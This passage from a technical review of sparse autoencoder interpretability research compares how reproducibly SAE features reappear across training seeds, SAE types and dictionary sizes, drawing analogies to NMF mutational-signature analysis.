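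The overlap also depends on the type of SAE, but studies disagree about which type gives more. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with the L1 penalty than with TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. According to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, *Position* also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs in the settings Song, Muhamed and colleagues chose.

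The results may differ partly because the studies use different measures. Song and colleagues average the similarity of matched latents, whereas Paulo and Belrose count the pairs above a threshold. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and 40% had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, but only 60% of pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold. Studies also differ in how many dead latents their SAEs have and in whether they count those latents.

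### A reappearance rate for each latent

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, allowed 64 to be active at once, and trained on 1 billion tokens. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a matching latent) / 95

where a match is any latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95%, which means a match in 91 or more of the other SAEs. An unstable latent has a rate of at most 5%, or four matches.

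This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it does not use the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. Allowing shared matches hardly matters, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents.

The average reappearance rate was about 75%. This is also the average share of latents that have a match in another run, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Ignoring the encoder makes matches easier to find, but the studies also used different models, activations and dictionary sizes, so the gap has no single explanation. As the nine-seed experiment suggested, latents differed greatly in how often they reappeared. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

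Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other types of SAE on the same layer. The table includes JumpReLU, in which each latent stays at zero below its own learned threshold. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
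| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, L1 was much more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. However, L1 with 91 active latents reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK with 32 and was still more stable. It used nearly three times as many active latents, though, which makes each activation harder to interpret.

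JumpReLU was more stable than TopK on this comparison too. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had 3.8% unstable latents and TopK had 11.8%, and JumpReLU needed only slightly more active latents. TopK became steadily less stable as more active latents were allowed, which Paulo and Belrose also found.

Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because elsewhere in the same paper Gerasimov and colleagues give different figures, 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, for what seems to be the same TopK setup. Differences between layers were larger. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share on GPT-2 fell from 21.9% in layer 4 to 3.1% in layer 10. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4.2% in layer 7 to 0.5% in layer 18.

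### Does more training help?

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Longer training therefore helps but probably would not remove the instability in this setup.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilise. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch of inputs, only 2% of their latents met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. With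 50 million tokens, 29% did. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% with 5 million tokens to 47% with 50 million.

These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With thousands of latents, this would almost never happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

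Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a random fraction of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it. The most important conditions are that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training gets close to it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on infinite data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The plateau at 8% suggests that TopK SAEs on GPT-2 fail one of Ghosh and colleagues' conditions, but it does not show whether several dictionaries are equally good or training stops at different local minima. Paulo and Belrose think local minima are the more likely explanation, and suspect that TopK makes the problem worse because a latent's activity jumps when it enters or leaves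 the top k.

### What the unstable latents do

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Among latents with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in the explanations of 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only a latent's explanation, GPT-5 correctly identified it as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

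Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers compared removing a random group of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents still reduced the explained variance much more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

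Losing an unstable latent therefore usually has little effect. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a rarely active latent could matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it. This evidence therefore doesn't show that someone looking for a rare behaviour can safely ignore unstable latents.

### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even if the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose some of the activations vary within a plane. One run could learn three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can produce any vector in the plane by adding non-negative amounts of two neighbouring latents. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latent in the other run, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, and none of the six would count as a match at a threshold of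 0.7.

The plane is an example of a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built from a few directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that latents are often unstable because different runs learn different directions within the same subspace. This resembles the freedom to mix NMF components without changing the fit.

They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values of the group's decoder matrix, scaled to sum to 1, the effective rank is

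exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

which equals the number of dimensions when the vectors use them all equally. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable ones.

They then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one run and checked how well those directions captured the unstable latents in another. The fit was nearly as good as within the original run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors also worked about as well on other runs, with an F₁ score of up to 0.73. So the unstable latents tend to occupy the same region in each run, even though their individual directions change.

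However, this region is large enough that considerable overlap is expected by chance. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of a random 768-dimensional vector. The result is much weaker than finding that the unstable latents share a few specific planes.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK SAEs on these data from different seeds, the latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true features. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar between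 runs than expected by chance.

Here the individual features were real, but the SAEs recovered only the region that contained them. The 20 features were on average only 18 degrees from their neighbours in the plane, so an SAE could replace one with another with little increase in its loss. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The clustering required knowing how many features to look for, so they present it as a diagnostic rather than a method for real networks.

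The artificial data show that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, but they do not establish that this happens in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues say that some unstable latents may have other causes. They also note that the sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on the 0.7 and 5% thresholds, though the main patterns held when they varied the thresholds.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that latents with close neighbours tend to be more stable, which surprised its authors. This fits less easily with the explanation that runs choose arbitrarily among nearby directions, since such latents should then be the least stable. The authors trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M and measured each latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had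 the higher average 82% of the time. Combining this average with five other statistics from the same run identified the stable latent 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

The stable latents seem to be the same features across seeds. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. A latent in a crowded region could look stable only because it was matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart, but the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. Having close neighbours is therefore not enough to make a latent unstable.

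These results depend on how many latents are active at once. With 64 active, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. With 128, 56% did, and with 256, only 3% did. At 256, most latents were hardly ever active, but this does not explain the drop, because only about 16% of the others were stable.

### Networks with random weights

Training SAEs on a network that has learned nothing can test whether a good explanation makes up for poor stability. If their latents get explanations as good as those for latents from a trained network, the explanations are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

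In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. To score an explanation, the language model judged whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

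In many settings, the random networks' latents scored about as well as the trained networks', though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that a random network passes on enough information about which token it received for an SAE to find latents that respond to particular words, which are easy to explain.

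Latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues object to using average explanation scores as evidence that SAEs find something in trained networks, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing there.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control with GPT-2 and also measured reappearance rates. With random weights, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents was much lower than in the trained network, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Measuring stability therefore revealed a problem that explanation scores did not, at least for this network. However, the comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it does not show that every stable latent in the trained network reflects something the network learned.

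### Pooling features from several runs

One way to find stable features is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, leaving out any whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

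The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on explanation scores (0.850 against 0.818) and on finding single latents that identify a given concept (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. A modest number of runs was enough to exclude most unstable latents.

The higher stability is partly automatic, as with the filter in consensus NMF, because the method selects latents that reappeared across runs. The small loss in reconstruction quality is more informative. But some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the brief extra training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Training several SAEs also takes a lot of compute for large models, and the method does not make a single run any more stable.

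### Changing how the SAE trains

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. With the penalty, the share of live latents that met the strict definition of a shared feature rose from under 2% to about 35% in TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M.

However, the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. With 40 latents active at once, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents.

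Jedryszek and Crook also report that the penalty raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%. Steering means adding a latent's decoder vector to the network's activations, and it succeeds if the generated text changes in the expected way. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation. If steering had failed with all 115, the rate would have been 8.0%.

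A different approach is to restrict how each latent's encoder and decoder relate. In a standard SAE, the two vectors can point in quite different directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require their inner product to equal 1 for every latent:

eᵢ · dᵢ = 1

where eᵢ is the encoder vector and dᵢ the decoder vector. The reason is clearest with one latent and no offsets. To reconstruct x perfectly, the SAE needs x = (e · x)d, so x must be a multiple of d. Substituting d for x gives e · d = 1. The constraint adds no settings to tune and leaves the encoder free to vary in every direction at right angles to d.

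In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, aligned training generally improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead latents. For TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries from different seeds were also more similar throughout training. They measured this by the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, and did not report how many latents had a one-to-one match. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which would otherwise stay near their random starting directions. The method looks promising because it adds almost no computation, but they tested it on only two families of models.

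Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder altogether by solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector, much as signature refitting does for each tumour. Across four vision and language settings, this improved consistency between seeds by 17.6% for the dictionary and 35.9% for the codes, compared with the average of six types of SAE. The larger gain for the codes makes sense, since the method changes how they are computed. However, that average is easier to beat than the most stable of the six.

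### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting values

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict the dictionary to directions close to the data. K-means clustering first finds a set of cluster centres, which represent typical activation vectors. Each decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these centres, with at most a small deviation. Thomas Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries more stable.

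In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improvement to the starting values. Fel and colleagues computed the cluster centres once and used them as the starting dictionary in every run, whereas the ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random values.

To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same cluster centres as a starting dictionary. They tested these SAEs on image data from the archetypal SAE's demonstration code and on text activations from Pythia 160M. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched latents, so lower values mean closer agreement.

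| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, images | Distance, text | Explained variance, images | Explained variance, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

With the same starting dictionary, the ordinary SAEs agreed more closely than the archetypal ones and reconstructed the data better. The archetypal restriction therefore did not cause the higher stability in these experiments.

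Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. They measured the distance between two dictionaries using the nearest latent, without one-to-one matching. On Pythia, this distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens of training, compared with a fall to 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal SAEs converged, but more slowly than SAEs without the archetypal restriction.

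Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate problem with cosine similarity. If the activations have a large average, vectors near the data all point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high even when they represent different things. The average cosine similarity between the cluster centres for the text data was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero after they subtracted the mean. *Archetypal SAE* describes a standardisation step that would prevent this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They subtracted the mean in the experiments above, so this problem does not explain the results in the table.

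The case against the original stability claim is strong, because the ordinary SAEs needed only the shared start to do better. The evidence that the archetypal restriction never helps is weaker. The image data came from a single category, rabbits, and the text data from one layer of one model. Brzozowski and Chung did not tune the settings or train for longer, and they developed aligned training, a competing method. *Archetypal SAE* appeared more than a year before their criticism, so it does not respond to them. The criticism has some independent support on reconstruction, because Gerasimov and colleagues could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct text activations competitively.

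If SAEs learn the same features because they shared a start, their agreement is not evidence that the data determine those features. The same is true of NMF runs that use a fixed starting rule. SAEs can also share a start by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this.

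## How dictionary size changes the features found

Dictionary size in an SAE corresponds to rank in NMF, and changing it can merge or split latents much as changing the rank merges or splits signatures. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) explains that raising the rank in principal component analysis keeps the existing components and adds new ones, whereas raising it in NMF can change the existing components too. Likewise, an SAE with twice as many latents is a new fit, not just the old dictionary with more latents added, so researchers have to work out how its latents relate to those of the smaller one.

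### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

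Feature absorption happens when a general latent stops being active on inputs that a more specific latent covers. Paulo and Belrose give an example from David Chanin and colleagues, in which one latent represents words starting with L and another represents the word "lion". The first latent should be active on "lion" but may not be, because training favours keeping few latents active. If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the information that the word starts with L, that latent can represent both facts alone. Someone using the general latent to detect words starting with L would then miss some of them, such as "lion", with no obvious explanation.

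This loosely resembles the way plain NMF distorts flat signatures such as SBS3, except that absorption also changes when a latent is active.

### Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and developed a method called stitching to compare them.

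Stitching means adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably had the information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, but Leask and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE predicted the result reasonably well. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. They called these novel latents and the rest reconstruction latents.

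Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities with it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

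Reconstruction latents need a different treatment, because adding them duplicates what is there. Leask and colleagues linked similar latents across the two SAEs and exchanged each linked group as a whole. The exchanges almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, since the paper describes it as an improvement on average in one place and as generally an increase in another. (Both could be true if a few large improvements outweighed many small losses.)

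Different random starts can't explain most of these differences. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found only 42%, but Leask and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, an L1 penalty and a looser matching rule. In their setup, doubling the dictionary changed the latents much more than changing the seed did.

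The split between novel and reconstruction latents depends on the similarity threshold. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 because latents above 0.4 tended to increase the error. The same similarity value can therefore mean different things in different models, and a threshold of 0.7 would have overcounted "new" features in Gemma.

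### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but describing a blue square then takes two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, it takes one. The sparsity rule therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Enlarging a dictionary can thus produce latents that combine features as well as latents that divide them.

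To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder vectors of the first. It reconstructs the decoder vector of each of the 49,152 latents in one GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

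Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent, along with five possible explanations of the latent itself. It picked the correct one 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the latents almost as well.

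This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are not the smallest possible units, but it doesn't establish what the smallest units are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Its dictionary size was also a choice, and a larger meta-SAE might split or combine the meta-latents.

### Size, sparsity and agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings of their SAEs on Pythia 160M one at a time. The share of latents that two seeds had in common fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

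They also considered whether absorption causes the disagreement. It is probably not the main cause, because earlier work found that absorption gets worse with longer training, whereas longer training increased agreement between their seeds. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they warn that the available test was designed mostly for SAEs trained at a different point in the network.

*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) reports a similar result for NMF. The study split a collection of face photographs into two halves, added noise to one, and ran NMF on each from the same random seed. The components of the two halves agreed well at rank 36 and less well at rank 72. At rank 108, about half agreed.

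Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on nine combinations of model and layer. The table shows six of these combinations and uses their definitions, in which a latent is unstable if it has a match in at most 5% of other runs and stable if it has a match in at least 95%.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 32,768 | Unstable, 65,536 | Stable, 16,384 | Stable, 65,536 |
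|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the unstable share of latents rose in five of the nine settings and fell in four. The stable share fell in seven, which broadly agrees with Paulo and Belrose. But the number of stable latents can rise while their share falls, because the dictionary is much larger. Even in layer 7 of Pythia, the worst case, the number rose from about 8,400 to 20,700. Some of these latents may be near-duplicates, because the matching rule lets several latents in one run match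 the same latent in another.

Changing only the number of active latents seems to leave many features recognisable. *FaCT* (2025) trained SAEs with the same dictionary size but 8, 16 or 32 active latents on an image classifier. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one.

### Is there a right size?

A factorisation into mutational signatures has a correct rank in principle, because a limited number of processes caused the mutations. The main danger of exceeding that rank is fitting noise.

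SAEs have far more data than a signature study, which might have 1,000 tumours. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 64 of 16,384 latents were active on each of 1 billion tokens, so the average latent was active about 3.9 million times during training. Noise can still affect very rare latents, since one that is active on one token in 10 million would have only 100 examples. For most latents, though, fitting noise is a minor concern, and held-out data would not show an obvious point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. Leask and colleagues' reconstruction error fell with every doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

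The greater danger is dividing something continuous at arbitrary points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that form manifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional shapes in activation space. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours, temperatures and years also form smooth shapes. These shapes affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the centre of one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

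An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, with the same latents active everywhere on the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this "capture". Alternatively, each latent can cover one region of the shape, like a tile. A larger dictionary allows more and smaller tiles, but the reconstruction error does not determine where their edges should be.

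Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as large as the number of dimensions in the model's activations, and found neither clean capture nor clean tiling. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, and the latents partly duplicated one another. The paper calls this dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For days of the week, the regions the latents covered had different shapes in different types of SAE, so the way an SAE divides a concept depends partly on its design.

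Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can also explain why training with different seeds produces different features, because different sets of tiles can represent the same shape equally well. That is plausible, but their main experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds.

Arbitrary tiles can also look stable if there are enough of them. In the earlier example of a plane, none of the three latents in each run matched. With 12 evenly spaced latents in each run, every latent is within 15 degrees of its nearest counterpart, so it has a match with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.97, even if the tiles have different edges. Finer tiling may partly explain why larger dictionaries had fewer unstable latents in some of Gerasimov and colleagues' settings. It probably doesn't explain most matches, because a shifted tile would usually overlap with two neighbours, whereas the second-best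 matches in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* had almost no correlation.

One response is to look for groups of latents, which should depend less on how finely the dictionary divides a concept. Bhalla and colleagues record each latent as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

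The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Latents that jointly capture a shape should have positive values, and latents that each cover a separate part of it should have strongly negative ones. A large value of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same shape.

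For three known concepts (colours, days and temperature), this method grouped the latents much more clearly than the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors did. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

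There is probably no single right dictionary size. A small dictionary misses features, as the "make sure" latent shows, while a large one may combine features or divide them too finely. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task. They measured how accurately the best single latent in each dictionary detected a known concept, and no size was best on every data set.

### Dictionaries with several sizes at once

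Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid committing to one size. The latents form nested groups, such as the first 128, a larger group that includes those 128, and finally the whole dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. If W(ℓ) contains the first ℓ decoder vectors and Z(ℓ) the matching codes, training minimises

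Σ p(ℓ) ‖X − W(ℓ)Z(ℓ)‖²

where the sum runs over the group sizes and p(ℓ) is the weight of each. The early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general features. A latent for punctuation marks might come early and one for commas later.

The order of latents within a group is still arbitrary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the idea by treating every possible ℓ as a group, so that each latent has its own place. They prove that under ideal conditions this recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. But their conditions already guarantee a unique dictionary apart from order and scale, so the theorem removes only the ambiguity of order, which matching algorithms can already deal with. It doesn't show that ordering would help when several different dictionaries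 fit.

Their experiments test that more directly. In artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, the average cosine similarity of matched latents between seeds was 0.66 for ordered SAEs, 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs and about 0.53 for two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. Similarity to the true features was 0.81 for ordered SAEs but only 0.48 for ordinary ones. The ordinary SAEs' latents were therefore more similar between seeds than they were to the true features, and mutational signatures can likewise be stable but wrong. In a second artificial test, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the others.

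On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs that had either fixed or randomly chosen group sizes, using 4,096 latents and nine seeds for each. The early latents of the ordered SAEs were more consistent than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less consistent, and the average over the whole dictionary was lower than for either kind of Matryoshka SAE. On Pythia 70M, the ordered SAEs' advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random group sizes disappeared after about 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed group sizes were more consistent than ordered ones. Ordering therefore seems useful for finding a short list of reproducible features, but not for making a whole dictionary reproducible. These comparisons do not include ordinary SAEs, so they do not show how much the Matryoshka design itself helps on real models.

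Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs on two collections of text, the Pile and Dolma. With different seeds, consistency between SAEs trained on different collections was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between SAEs trained on the same collection. With the same seed, the ordered SAEs reached about 0.8, but many of their later latents had probably changed little from their shared starting values.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared a related design, HierarchicalTopK, with ordinary SAEs. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations with several different numbers of active latents. On GPT-2, 2.8% of its latents were unstable and 71.6% were stable, compared with 9.8% and 52.2% for ordinary TopK with 64 active latents. HierarchicalTopK explained slightly less variance (0.876 against 0.892), but this doesn't account for the whole gain in stability, because ordinary TopK with 32 active latents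 explained even less and was still less stable than HierarchicalTopK.

### Factorising activations directly

Researchers can also apply matrix factorisation directly to activations, without training an SAE. Plain NMF requires a table with no negative numbers, which rules out most language model activations. Many researchers therefore use semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts in H non-negative but lets the components in W have entries of either sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF for this reason to find concepts in models that process both images and text.

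Dropping the restriction on W makes the factorisation less identifiable. In the two-signature example, the first signature could move away from the second only as far as 1.2A − 0.2B, because going further would make an entry negative. Semi-NMF has no such limit, so 2A − B or 10A − 9B would fit the same tumours just as well, with non-negative exposures. It therefore needs an additional rule, such as sparsity, to narrow the choice of components, as non-negativity does in plain NMF.

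Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) added such a rule in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They applied semi-NMF to the neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only the largest entries of each component so that each combined relatively few neurons. Their ranks of 100, 200, 300 and 400 are closer to the number of signatures in a signature analysis than to the number of latents in an SAE with tens of thousands.

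At rank 100, more than three-quarters of the components responded more to text about their supposed concept than to neutral text. They were about as good as latents from large public SAEs on this test, and better at steering the models' output. But the steering comparison used 100 random latents from each public SAE, many of which may be narrow, while semi-NMF with only 100 components has to concentrate on common patterns. The components also did better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

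Shafran and colleagues then reduced the rank in steps, factorising the components themselves each time. In the reverse of feature splitting, components for single days merged into broader ones, such as one for the weekend, and eventually into one for days in general.

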